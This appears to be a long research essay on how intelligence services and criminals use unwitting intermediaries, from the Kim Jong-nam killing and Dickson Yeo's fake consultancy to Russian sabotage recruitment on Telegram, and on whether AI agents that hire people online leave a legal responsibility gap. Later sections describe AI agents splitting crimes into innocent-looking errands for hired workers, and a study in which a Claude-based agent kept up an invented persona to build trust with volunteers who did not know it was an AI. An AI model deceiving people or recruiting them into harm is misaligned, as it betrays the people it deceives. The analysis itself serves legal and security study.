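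In April 2025 the judge sentenced McMahon to 18 months in prison. The Bureau describes him as the first American police officer convicted in connection with Fox Hunt. President Trump pardoned him that November, but the pardon did not settle what McMahon had known.

### Paid by the task

Premise, a San Francisco company, ran an app that paid users small sums for tasks such as photographing a shop or noting the price of groceries. Users signed up and chose tasks themselves, so nobody had to develop a relationship with them. They did not learn which customer had ordered a task. In June 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Premise's customers included the American military as well as ordinary businesses, and that the company had received at least $5 million for military projects since 2017. In a 2019 proposal for American special forces in Afghanistan, Premise offered to have users map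 mosques, banks and internet cafés, and to collect data on mobile and Wi-Fi signals, though the proposal does not prove that anybody did the work.

A user could hardly have noticed anything wrong. The same photograph of a bank could be useful to a market researcher or a soldier, and a phone can record nearby signals while its owner takes the picture. Even the authorities could not tell whom a task was for. In February 2022, as Russia invaded, Ukraine's armed forces accused the Premise app of gathering targets for the Russians. Premise denied this and suspended its work in the country. Whether or not the accusation was true, users there risked being taken for spies.

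Of these cases, Premise is the closest to what an AI agent might do through a gig platform. It needed no front organisation because the company was real and operated openly. Buying information this way was also legal, which made the arrangement much easier to sustain than a kidnapping plot.

In September 2008 Anthony Curcio used job applicants as decoys for a robbery in Monroe, Washington. He advertised outdoor maintenance work at $28.50 an hour on Craigslist, a classified-ads website, and told applicants to wait near a bank in a yellow vest, safety goggles, a respirator mask and, if they had one, a blue shirt. About a dozen men came. Curcio, dressed the same way, pepper-sprayed an armoured-car guard, took around $400,000 and escaped down a creek while police looked for a man in a yellow vest.

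The men could have noticed that no foreman had come and no company had taken their details, but plenty of casual work starts like that, and the robbery was over by the time the missing foreman seemed odd. Curcio needed them to stay unaware for less than an hour. They didn't have to keep quiet, because they knew only what they had read in the advertisement. He was caught through other evidence, including a report from a homeless man who had seen him behaving suspiciously near the bank some weeks earlier and noted his number plate. Investigators also matched his DNA to part of the discarded disguise.

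### How courts decide what someone knew

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind. An unwitting intermediary commits the act without the required state of mind, which only the sponsor has. Under the rule of innocent agency, the law treats the intermediary's act as the sponsor's, even if the sponsor took no physical part in it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who compared the person who does the deed to "a puppet".

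In the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, an Englishman gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child, though the wife had handed over the apple. In Cogan and Leak, decided in 1975, a husband led his friend Cogan to believe that the wife consented to sex when she did not. A jury convicted Cogan, but the Court of Appeal overturned his conviction because of his mistaken belief, while upholding the husband's. Krook writes, incorrectly, that nobody charged Cogan. American federal law similarly holds responsible anyone who deliberately causes another person to commit a criminal act.

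An intermediary who does know something may be guilty of helping. English law requires that a helper at least know the "essential matters" of the offence, a test Krook takes from the 1950 case of Johnson v Youden. Which matters are essential depends on the charge. If Aisyah had known that the liquid was poison, it would not have mattered whether she thought James was Japanese or North Korean. McMahon's belief about his sponsor, however, was central to the charge of acting as an unregistered agent, because following somebody for a company is legally different from following him for a foreign government. The Monroe decoys and the Premise users needed no defence of ignorance, because standing near a bank and photographing a shop are not crimes.

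Many people fall between knowing and not knowing. Deliberately staying in that position is legally called wilful blindness. In Global-Tech v SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough. Krook expects the doctrine to apply to gig workers who suspect a crime and deliberately don't ask.

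Other countries make the prosecution's task easier for some offences. Singapore's drug law presumes that someone who possesses a drug knows what it is, so a courier who claims to have been fooled must prove it. In *Public Prosecutor v Rahmat bin Karimon and another* (2018), a drug-trafficking case, the Singapore High Court considered presumed knowledge, actual knowledge and wilful blindness separately. Courts also have to decide what people knew when they forwarded money or parcels for a supposed employer.

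Courts infer what defendants knew from their conduct, and the killing of Kim Jong-nam shows how uncertain that can be. In August 2018 the judge at the women's trial found that the prosecution had presented enough evidence to require a defence. *Judge Finds Conspiracy to Kill Kim With VX, Women to Testify* (Ng, 2018) reports that he inferred an intention to kill from the attack on Kim's eyes, where the poison would enter faster, and from the women's rush to separate washrooms. He thought they looked tense before they washed their hands and relaxed afterwards. He was also not persuaded by the prank story, because "The sole purpose of a prank is fun," as quoted in *Malaysia* (Azmi and Mustafa, 2018).

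That remark fits the person who arranges a prank better than a person paid to perform one. Gooi had a simpler explanation for the washing, that the women's hands were oily. Rushing away also fits Aisyah's claim that Chang had told her to leave quickly. The judge had heard six months of evidence and may have had better reasons than these. But the ruling was on whether the trial should continue, and the women had not yet testified.

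Neither woman's murder charge reached a verdict. In March 2019 the prosecutor withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* notes that this was not an acquittal, and that the evidence against her was weaker than the camera footage of Huong. DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (1 April 2019) reports that Huong had just pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and that the court had said she would leave prison in May. According to NDTV, that charge was "causing injury", and she was the only person convicted over the killing. Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* attributes both women's release to negotiations between governments.

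So we can't infer from the different outcomes which woman knew more. Diplomacy affected one case, as a presidential pardon affected McMahon's. Written records were probably more important in his trial than any testimony about his state of mind. He had discussed the job in emails and text messages, whereas the judge in Malaysia had to infer the two women's state of mind from the way they walked to the toilet.

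Innocent agency also depends on finding the person who directed the act. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the morning of the killing, and Aisyah and Huong were the only suspects in custody. The two women, who knew the least, spent two years in prison while the people who by every account had supplied the poison were out of reach.

### Does hiring by an AI leave nobody responsible?

Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, argues that AI agents that hire people will leave a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which the law can hold nobody responsible. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, which pays its members for recruiting others, and hires people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The hired workers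 may think they have joined an ordinary start-up, and the agent cannot be guilty because the law does not recognise it as a person.

He considers five scenarios: this one, a user who wants a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a team of agents that instruct one another. In each he asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. By his count, one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, nine are no, and ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected.

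Krook counts parties rather than crimes, so nine of 20 escaping conviction does not mean that the law fails almost half the time. Five of the nine are the AI agent, counted once in each scenario, which nobody would expect to be convicted under present law. Two more are the user and the developer in the pyramid-scheme example. Another is the unidentified user, who may well be guilty but whom the police cannot find. The ninth is presumably the developer in the scenario with many agents, whom Krook calls "very unlikely" to be liable.

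The pyramid scheme example holds up against this objection. If the workers really were ignorant, nobody in that example has the state of mind that the crime requires. The doctrine of innocent agency doesn't help, because it assigns guilt to whoever used the innocent person, and here that is software. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on a platform where AI agents hire people, argues that no earlier tool routinely produced instructions that its own operator could not foresee. But in the commentary's main example, a user asks for everything about one person's daily routine, and an agent splits the surveillance into harmless errands for different workers. If the user's purpose is criminal, the user's criminal intent is easy to identify, much as prosecutors identified it among the people accused of hiring detectives to watch Alinejad.

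The law can hold people responsible without a guilty mind. Someone who carelessly causes harm can be liable in negligence, which in English law requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm and loss that follow from the breach. Krook accepts this but doubts that negligence claims will often succeed, because the harm must be foreseeable and an agent may take hundreds of steps that its user never considered. He may be asking for too much foresight, since English courts usually ask whether somebody could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Krook also expects users to find it harder to claim they were surprised as the risks become common knowledge.

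The case against developers could be stronger still, since courts expect more of professionals. Under one formula Krook cites, conduct is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is usually taken to be the burden of preventing it. Having a person approve an agent's first payment to a stranger is a small burden, so omitting that step could be negligent even if the probability of serious harm is small. Developers could defend themselves by showing that they followed a respectable professional standard, or that a user deliberately broke the safeguards and so broke the chain of causation.

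Negligence law still has large gaps. It mostly leads to compensation, and only extreme carelessness about life and safety is a crime. The victim must also have suffered the right kind of loss. English courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, which is the kind most victims of a pyramid scheme would have. If a shipping-data firm's agent hired Marta to watch warships, the injured party would be a state with a secret to protect, and it is hard to see what that state could sue for.

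Companies are easier to find than anonymous users, and they have money. But English criminal law has traditionally judged a company's guilt by that of the few senior people who represent its "controlling mind and will". If no director knew what the agent was doing, the company is not guilty under this test. Britain has added offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud, which do not require a guilty director but normally require a person acting for the company to have committed the underlying crime. Neither an AI agent nor an innocent worker fits that description well.

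Krook's most promising answer comes from an Australian case, Productivity Partners v ACCC (2024), in which judges reasoned that a company's intentions can lie in the systems it sets up, so a court need not find one guilty employee. A firm that gave an AI agent a payment account, told it to get results by any means and never looked at its messages would have chosen that system. Krook says that applying this idea to AI companies would require changes to civil and criminal law.

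The objection therefore holds for many harms where the victims are identifiable and a solvent firm is behind the agent. It is much weaker for crimes against the public, or for agents whose owners nobody can trace. The remaining gap is narrower than Krook's count suggests, and it concerns punishment more than compensation.

Krook's proposed remedy for workers is harder to defend. He wants strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for both users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge. He also warns that when the user is unknown, the worker may be the only human police can identify, which gives police a strong incentive to hold someone responsible. Aisyah and Huong were in roughly that position. Strict liability would remove the one defence that separates a deceived worker from an accomplice, and it would not make the user who hid behind the agent any easier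 to find.

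## How do states now recruit strangers online?

The men who hired Siti Aisyah had to meet her, film her, fly her to Cambodia and stand in the airport on the day. Intelligence services now do much of this work by message from another country, in two different ways. They commission reports from people with useful knowledge, in the name of a consultancy, a think tank or a journalist. They also pay people who may know nothing useful to photograph, carry or burn things.

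### A consultancy that bought reports

In 2015 Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, gave a talk in Beijing on politics in Southeast Asia. Several people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. Much as his own recruits later did, he began writing for clients without knowing their real employer. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence officers. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army. He refused but kept working for them. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which sets out the facts Yeo and prosecutors agreed on when he pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an illegal foreign agent.

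The officers gradually shifted their questions from Southeast Asia to the United States. Around 2018, one of them told Yeo to invent a consulting company and advertise jobs on a recruitment website. Yeo gave it the same name as a prominent American public and government relations firm. That presumably spared him much of the work of backstopping the company, since an applicant who looked up the name would find a real business.

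More than 400 people sent him their résumés. Yeo told investigators that 90% of them were American military and government personnel with security clearances. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the case, *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty*, states the 90% figure as fact, but the agreed statement attributes it to Yeo. He passed the interesting résumés to one of the Chinese officers. The advertisement was therefore useful even if no applicant ever wrote anything for him, because it led people with clearances to identify themselves.

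Yeo also looked for targets on a professional networking website. After he contacted a few, the site's algorithm began suggesting others, and he checked the new batch almost every day. He later said it felt almost like an addiction. The site's ordinary service automated much of the search for targets, which had once taken an officer months of watching.

The agreed facts describe three people who wrote for Yeo. A civilian with money troubles who worked on the Air Force's F-35B programme wrote a report and told Yeo what Japan's purchase of the aircraft might mean for the region. An army officer assigned to the Pentagon answered the advertisement, wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and received at least $2,000. A State Department employee wrote about a serving member of the cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000.

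Yeo told his writers that the reports were for clients in Asia, which was true but incomplete. The army officer seems not to have known of any covert purpose. It is less clear whether the State Department employee was also unaware. He feared losing his pension if his department discovered that he had given Yeo information. He may only have been thinking of rules about outside work, but he knew he was doing something his employer would punish.

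One of the Chinese officers later wanted classified information from the man at the Pentagon, and offered Yeo more money if he could make the man a permanent source. Yeo flew back to the United States in November 2019, planning to ask him and to reveal that he worked for the Chinese government. US authorities arrested Yeo at the airport, so nobody knows how the man would have answered. A judge later sentenced Yeo to 14 months in prison.

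Yeo's plan to confess is the most informative part of the case because it suggests that he did not expect the officer to stay unwitting once asked for classified documents. Consultancies routinely buy analysis, so a request for it raises no alarm, but no honest client asks for classified documents. The harmless reports were still worth having, since an informed insider's opinion about policy can be useful even if it contains no secrets.

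The operation was also less remote than the advertisement suggests. Yeo met one Chinese contact about 20 times and another about 25 times. He lived in Washington for roughly half of 2019, went to think-tank events, and met the army officer in person several times.

Security services in the targeted countries think the method is still in use. American counterintelligence officials warned in April 2025 that foreign services were posing as consultancies and headhunters to reach current and former government employees. In November 2025, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament about two people on LinkedIn who, it said, were recruiting for China's Ministry of State Security. China rejected the accusation. Such warnings are better evidence of how often recruiters approach people than of how often people accept.

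### Articles for an editor who never asked

North Korean hackers did without the company, the meetings and even the money. In October 2022 Daniel DePetris, an American foreign-policy analyst, received an email that appeared to come from Jenny Town, the director of the research group 38 North, commissioning an article. Reuters reported that December that the sender was a suspected North Korean spy. DePetris learned that Town had not requested the article when he contacted her with follow-up questions.

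The hackers belonged to a group that Microsoft called Thallium and others call Kimsuky. The group had usually written to experts to steal passwords or infect computers. Now it asked for their opinions, and some analysts delivered whole papers or manuscript reviews before they learned who had requested the work. One message offered $300 for a review. A Microsoft researcher told Reuters that the hackers had never paid anyone and did not intend to.

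The hackers put far less effort into their cover than Wolf's officers did. They impersonated a real person with an established reputation, and the cover had to last for only a few emails. They did not need separate confirmation that the analyst had done the work, because it arrived in their inbox. But one message to the real Jenny Town was enough to expose them.

### Errands advertised by the million

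After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats. The head of MI5 has said the great majority were spies. Russia's services partly replaced them with disposable agents, many of whom were found through Telegram, a messaging app with large public chats.

The independent news outlet Vot Tak found more than 20 million advertisements with concealed offers of sabotage in Telegram job chats since the start of 2026, according to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries*. They appeared in Russian-language chats in more than 25 countries. If the count ends on 1 June, as Vot Tak's map does, the average is over 130,000 a day.

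The Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT's version of the same investigation, *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026), describes the posts as nearly identical. The 20 million posts are therefore copies of a much smaller number of offers, and nobody could have typed them by hand. Many of the accounts that posted them lasted only a few days. More than 80% had telephone numbers from India, Iran or Arab countries. In some Polish chats, advertisers can place vacancies programmatically through a paid bot, according to The Insider's *“Job portal” in Poland is used by pro-Russian forces to recruit saboteurs*.

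The advertisements offer an easy side job or simple technical work, but the pretence ends quickly. When Vot Tak's journalists replied as job seekers, recruiters openly discussed crimes in private messages, sent price lists for arson and asked for video reports as proof. One offered $1,500 to burn a NATO military vehicle in Lithuania. Others offered $3,000 to attack a target in Poland with Ukrainian ties or to burn down a Ukrainian association's office in Riga.

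The decoys in the Monroe robbery knew only what was in the advertisement. When states recruit online, the advertisement collects replies from people who need money, and the recruiter then looks among them for someone willing to commit a crime. He can ask that person to set a fire without inventing an innocent explanation, and has to hide only who wants it set.

The journalists could not identify who was paying the recruiters, but the targets and the timing of one offer point to Russia. A recruiter offered money for information that would supposedly confirm drone launches from Lithuania against Russia. A few days later, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service publicly claimed that Ukraine was planning such launches from the Baltic states. In the Czech Republic, a recruiter asked about buying electric igniters a month before a fire at a drone factory in Pardubice, but the timing alone doesn't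 show that the two were connected.

### From posters to arson

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC have compiled the fullest public record of the resulting attacks. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and identifies 172 people who took part. Poland had 31 of the incidents and France 20.

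Payment was the most important motive. Recruits often started with a simple task for a very small sum. The tasks and payments then grew, and some tasks eventually involved major arson or explosives. Polish authorities arrested five Ukrainians and Belarusians whom they accused of photographing infrastructure, hanging posters and painting graffiti for Russian intelligence. NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram* describes a Ukrainian teenager in Poland who met another Ukrainian, a 16-year-old boy, in a Telegram dating chat. The 16-year-old offered him work painting graffiti and handing out leaflets, and later a job as a courier. They became friends and rode scooters together, and the 16-year-old always paid.

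Starting with a small request is a familiar technique from traditional espionage. It draws on the wish for consistency that Burkett described, since someone who has already taken money for a poster may find it awkward to object to the next job. It also lets a handler in another country test whether the recruit exists, turns up and sends usable pictures. If the recruit fails, the handler has lost perhaps a few dozen euros.

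Not every recruiter does this. Vot Tak's correspondent in Lithuania received a first assignment that combined reconnaissance and arson. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), a recruiter began by telling an undercover reporter to practise with a firebomb and send a video, with payment in cryptocurrency only after a mission. Perhaps such recruiters get so many replies that they can frighten most people off and still find enough recruits.

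The pay varies widely. Telegram channels posing as British right-wing extremists offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. According to ICCT, most people who travelled to another country for an attack received only a few hundred euros, while committed supporters of the Kremlin often got several thousand for more ambitious jobs. Lithuanian prosecutors said that the 17-year-old Ukrainian who set fire to an Ikea store in Vilnius in May 2024 had been promised €10,000 and an old BMW. Many of the other large figures are also promises, and recruits have little recourse if their handlers don't pay.

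Ukraine's government-run Center for Countering Disinformation claims that recruiters used a different lure, offering people in Moldova, Serbia and elsewhere $300–500 and a paid two-week trip with outdoor activities (Ukrinform, *Network recruiting locals for sabotage operations in EU on behalf of Russia*). Those who went allegedly found themselves in a camp that taught them to fly drones and use incendiary devices. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a strong motive to publicise such stories, so this claim needs support from another source.

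### Who takes the work?

The largest group among the 172 people ICCT found came from former Soviet countries and were living elsewhere in Europe, many as refugees from Ukraine. Most of this group were in their thirties to fifties, and they were often in debt, unemployed or in manual jobs. The popular image of the disposable agent is a teenager with a phone, but only about one in seven of the 172 were 21 or younger. Eleven were under 18, the youngest of them 16, and another fourteen were 18 to 21.

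Researchers at Leiden University reached a similar result from a partly overlapping set of cases. Most of the 127 recruits they studied were men in their thirties, and about a third had criminal records. In ICCT's set, the share with criminal records was 26%, or 44 people.

About 95% of the people in the ICCT dataset had no formal tie to a Russian intelligence agency, but roughly nine in ten acted with at least one other person. Telegram was one source of recruits, but friends also recruited friends, and Russian handlers found people in prisons. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from acquaintances who had stayed in occupied territory and now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Eleven Serbs were arrested in 2025 over provocations that included leaving pigs' heads outside mosques around Paris. They had reportedly trained for their missions in Serbia with an instructor.

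The word "disposable" is also a little misleading. The Leiden researchers found that handlers had used about a third of their recruits more than once. Someone who has already done one job without getting caught is more useful than a stranger, even to a sponsor who would do nothing to save him.

### The dance teacher in Petrozavodsk

In September 2026 public broadcasters from Germany, Lithuania, the Czech Republic and Spain reported that Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban-born salsa teacher in Petrozavodsk in north-western Russia, had run one of these networks. Over four months in 2024, under the names "Dios" and "Adrian", he allegedly directed a group of mostly Latin American recruits who carried out reconnaissance and arson in four EU countries. EUalive's *Investigation* (2026) summarises the broadcasters' findings.

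He posted job advertisements on Telegram and Facebook. In one, posted in a group for people seeking work in Poland, he offered photography work. In another, aimed at Spanish speakers in Russia, he sought people with military experience in surveillance and tactics and promised $1,500 plus a bonus for each operation. He then arranged travel and hotels and sent satellite images of the targets.

Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa, a former Colombian soldier, had said he wanted to join the Ukrainian forces. In July 2024 he travelled to Romania, where investigators say he photographed oil wells, a petrol station and a recycling plant in preparation for destroying them. Police detained him before he could carry out an attack. He has always maintained that he was only trying to reach Ukraine. If that is what he believed, he was working for Russia, the country he meant to fight, under a false flag as complete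 as any that Wolf arranged. In 2025 Romania's Supreme Court upheld his six-year sentence for attempted sabotage.

The group's main target in Lithuania was a company in Šiauliai that made radio-monitoring equipment for Ukraine. Two attempts to burn it in September 2024 failed. The first pair of arsonists were a Spaniard and a man with Spanish and Colombian citizenship. The second pair, a Russian and a Belarusian, had travelled from Spain. According to ICCT, the network also sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. It apparently needed more proof than a video from the arsonist.

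Estimates of the network's size vary with what each source counts. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* reports a dozen or more recruits. EUalive reports at least nine arrests across Europe and two prison sentences of six to eight years. In Lithuania alone, Tähismaa (2026), in *Meedia uuring*, counts seven suspects in custody and three the authorities are still looking for, including Romagoza. The studio in Petrozavodsk posted a new video of Romagoza dancing in April 2026, after Lithuania had named him.

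### The parcel with the massage pillows

Most of the people above knew that they were breaking the law. The clearest examples of people who may not have known come from a 2024 plot to send incendiary devices through commercial couriers. Weiss and Kopaleishvili (2025) reconstructed the route in *Revealed* with reporters from five other outlets.

That summer Andrei Baburov, who ran a logistics company in St Petersburg, heard from an old shipmate from the Soviet navy, who said their former submarine commander had cancer and needed somebody in Latvia to collect a parcel for his relatives. Baburov understood that it held medicine or neck massage pillows. He later told reporters, "When the commander asks…" He turned to Vasily Kovacs, a Ukrainian in his early sixties who lived in Latvia and whose son was Baburov's godchild.

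Kovacs and two nephews collected the parcel and drove it to Vilnius. Nobody met them. By Baburov's account, Kovacs was angry about this, left the car unlocked while he went to charge his phone, and came back to find the parcel gone. A Ukrainian ex-convict named Vyacheslav Chebanenko had taken it, on instructions from a Telegram account called "Jarik Deppa".

Chebanenko divided the goods into four parcels with a device hidden in each and left them in a rented flat. Aleksandr Šuranovas, a Lithuanian with a fraud conviction, was supposed to fetch and post them, but he got lost and never found the address. Chebanenko had to go back, disarm the devices and pack everything together again. The consignment then travelled to Moldova and returned to Riga on a tourist bus.

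Kovacs had hurt himself in a motorcycle accident by then, so Baburov asked another former submariner, Aleksandr Katser, instead, and sent him old photographs of them together in the navy. Katser's stepson fetched the parcel from the bus station after midnight. Kovacs, now well enough to travel, had begun to wonder why anyone needed so many couriers for something that could go by post. But he felt unable to refuse his son's godfather, and he drove it to Vilnius a second time.

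On 19 July Šuranovas finally posted four parcels. One caught fire at Leipzig airport shortly before workers were due to load it onto a plane. Another burned at a depot near Warsaw and a third at a warehouse in Birmingham. Polish security officers intercepted the fourth. Nobody was hurt.

Weiss and Kopaleishvili write that about a dozen people had handled the consignment, some of them unwitting. Latvian authorities arrested Katser and both nephews and later released all three. Lithuanian prosecutors charged Kovacs, a retired horse breeder, with belonging to a terrorist group. He denies it, and a relative says he thought he was carrying massage pillows. At his home, police found a pistol with its serial number scraped off and what looked like a device for jamming phones. These are unusual things for him to have, but they do not show what he believed was in the parcel.

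In this plot, the men who armed and posted the devices took orders from a stranger on Telegram. They had criminal pasts and accepted a crime for money. The couriers who may have been innocent came in through old friendships, by way of a commander, a godfather and a set of old photographs. They asked few questions, but it is not obvious that any of them would have driven a mysterious parcel across a border for an unknown account.

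Using people who understood so little was also slow and risky. The parcel spent almost a month going round Europe, with two missed handovers and an injured driver. A thief could have taken it from the unlocked car. Kovacs had no reason to think it was important, so he was unlikely to guard it.

"Jarik Deppa" gave all his orders remotely. Weiss and Kopaleishvili identified him as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a Russian smuggler, and concluded that he was a middleman. Above him was another Telegram account, "VWarrior", which a GRU unit reportedly ran. That account had earlier hired Vladyslav Derkavets, who later became one of the plot's couriers, to turn the proceeds of text-message fraud into cryptocurrency. A Polish court convicted Derkavets of money laundering in 2023, and by the following summer he was arming the parcels. Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Eurojust,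 the EU's judicial agency, counted 22 suspects in Lithuania and Poland.

### How many recruits knew?

Someone who sets fire to a warehouse for money knows that it is a crime. Only the disposable agents who took photographs, hung posters or carried parcels could have thought the job was legal. For most disposable agents, it is unclear whether they knew whom they were working for.

No dataset gives a full count of the recruits who knew whom they served. Among the 172, ICCT identified 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views. All but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence, so at least 25 recruits, or about 15%, were witting. For the other 146, the evidence is only impressionistic. The young recruits often did not know who the real client was, and EUalive reports that most members of Romagoza's network did not know whom they ultimately served.

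Some people involved in an attack may know whom they are serving while others do not. In March 2024 three men burned a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. They filmed the fire, and the video went to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old who was in contact with the Russian paramilitary group Wagner. Sahuquillo (2026), in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*, cites the British investigation's finding that the three did not know they were working for Russia. Earl did know. ICCT gives his group as an example of recruits acting out of conviction, which may fit Earl but cannot describe the three men. Sahuquillo writes that Wagner reached Earl through Telegram, but ICCT lists his group among those who approached the Russians.

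Other handlers gave false reasons for the job. After one arson attempt failed, they posted a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. Anyone who took that job would have been wrong about both the sponsor and the purpose, but would still have been guilty of arson.

Claims of ignorance need some caution. Working for a foreign state usually brings a heavier sentence than working for an anonymous criminal, so defendants have good reason to say they never guessed. Some probably did guess, since few parties would pay a stranger to burn equipment on its way to Ukraine.

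### Failures, and the recruits nobody counted

The first ICCT and GLOBSEC study covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, recruits carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, or 19%. The true failure rate must be higher, because an attack can be carried out and still achieve nothing, as happened with both attempts in Šiauliai. Nobody has counted the recruits who took an advance and disappeared, or who changed their minds on the way.

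Some successful sabotage also goes unrecognized. When a home-improvement store in Łódź caught fire in July 2024, local media blamed badly stored garden chemicals. Polish prosecutors later confirmed to Weiss and Kopaleishvili that it was sabotage. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but they rarely find out who was responsible.

The 172 people in the dataset are therefore those whom police or journalists identified, and they are probably not typical. Clumsy recruits get caught more often, as do those who keep messages on their phones, which may make Telegram look more important than it is. Dividing 172 by 20 million advertisements would not give a response rate, because the first figure counts people in Europe over four years and the second counts copies of posts in half a year.

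Some of the largest numbers come from Ukraine, and they too are based on people who were caught. Vot Tak found 47 convictions for sabotage or terrorism in Ukrainian court records from 2026, 33 of which mentioned recruitment through Telegram. Ukraine's security service told the outlet that it had documented more than 1,400 crimes commissioned by Russia since 2023, including about 800 in 2025.

It is unclear whether the campaign in the rest of Europe is growing. The International Institute for Strategic Studies found that attacks almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, while the Leiden researchers saw a marked fall in 2025. But cases often become public only when an investigation ends. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its 2026 update, 29 dated from before the second half of 2025. The fall in 2025 may therefore be partly due to cases that had not yet been made public, and ICCT concluded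 that the campaign had not abated.

Officials use wider definitions. In EBU's *Playing with fire*, Jan Lipavský, then the Czech foreign minister, cited 500 suspicious incidents in Europe in 2024, 100 of them attributed to Russia. His figure included cyberattacks and information operations, so it cannot be compared with a count of only fires and parcels.

### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran has used much the same approach inside Israel. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported uncovering 13 serious cases of Iranian espionage in 2024, in which prosecutors indicted 27 Israelis. It described this as a 400% rise on the year before. These, too, are counts of people who were caught, and they leave out everyone who ignored a message or did one small job and stopped.

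In July 2024 Shin Bet announced the arrest of Elimelech Stern, a young ultra-Orthodox man from Beit Shemesh. A Telegram user called "Anna Elena" had paid him in cryptocurrency to put up posters and hide money in agreed places, and had asked him to leave threatening packages at people's homes. He brought in two other Israelis to help. When the user asked him to kill someone, he refused.

A couple from Ramat Gan, arrested that autumn, allegedly went further. Vladislav Viktorsson, 30, started with graffiti and posters. According to Shin Bet, he then burned cars in a Tel Aviv park and eventually agreed to carry out an assassination. He and his 18-year-old partner had received about $5,000 in total. ICCT found the same progression from graffiti to arson in Europe, although the handlers there served a different government.

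It is hard to tell whom such recruits thought they were working for, since an anonymous customer for protest posters could be an activist. But Moti Maman, an Israeli businessman in his seventies, knew he was dealing with Iran. Iranian officers smuggled him into the country twice to discuss killing Israeli leaders, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in April 2025.

Iran may have begun to hire this way in Europe too. In 2026 a previously unknown group, Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiya, claimed nearly twenty attacks there, and researchers suspect it is a front for the Iranian government. In at least one French case, someone used Snapchat to recruit several teenagers and a 21-year-old, who did not know exactly whom they were working for.

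### Do services use AI to make the approach?

There is some evidence that states use AI to write requests to experts. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a set of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users posed as journalists and analysts and had the model write and translate their messages. This is close to commissioning a report from an expert, with AI handling the correspondence. But OpenAI did not attribute the accounts to a named intelligence service, and people still chose the targets and decided what to ask.

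The evidence on paid errands shows much automation but no clear case of AI. The scripts that copy advertisements into thousands of chats don't require AI. UNITED24 Media's *Telegram Bot Allegedly Recruits Pro-Russian Supporters in Europe for Espionage and Sabotage* describes an account called "Privet Bot" that European security agencies link to Russian intelligence. OCCRP and its partners traced the account through promotions in Telegram channels. A Telegram bot can be a simple program that returns fixed replies. Dylan Earl corresponded at length with an account of that name before the London fire, so a person may have been answering at least some of the time.

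Pro-Russian operators already have the means to do more. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses AI-Powered Telegram Bots to Shape Public Opinion* reports on an account that posted a comment about every 36 seconds and adapted each one to the discussion. The account was spreading propaganda to everyone in the chat and did not have to persuade anyone to act offline. Still, software that can follow an argument in a public chat could presumably answer a job applicant.

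The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it has not happened. Police usually have the recruit's phone, which holds short messages about places and prices, but the handler's records are on a computer in Russia or Iran. A recruit who never heard the handler's voice could not tell investigators whether a person had been writing to him, and in most of these cases nobody would have had a reason to ask.

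## Can AI systems win a stranger's trust and keep up a false identity?

Most of the recruits in these recent cases knew their handler only as a name in a messaging app. A language model could have written the handler's messages if it could win a stranger's trust and stay in character for as long as the job took. Wolf's service invested heavily in officers who could do both. Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of that work, usually with volunteers and small requests.

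### A week with two partners on WhatsApp

The experiment closest to a recruiter's work comes from research on romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to chat with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, but not that one of the partners was an AI agent.

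The human and AI partners both used invented personas and followed a week-long plan that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training. The AI agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4o summarised earlier chats so that the agent could refer back to them. The researchers made the agent write short, informal messages, pause before answering and go offline at night.

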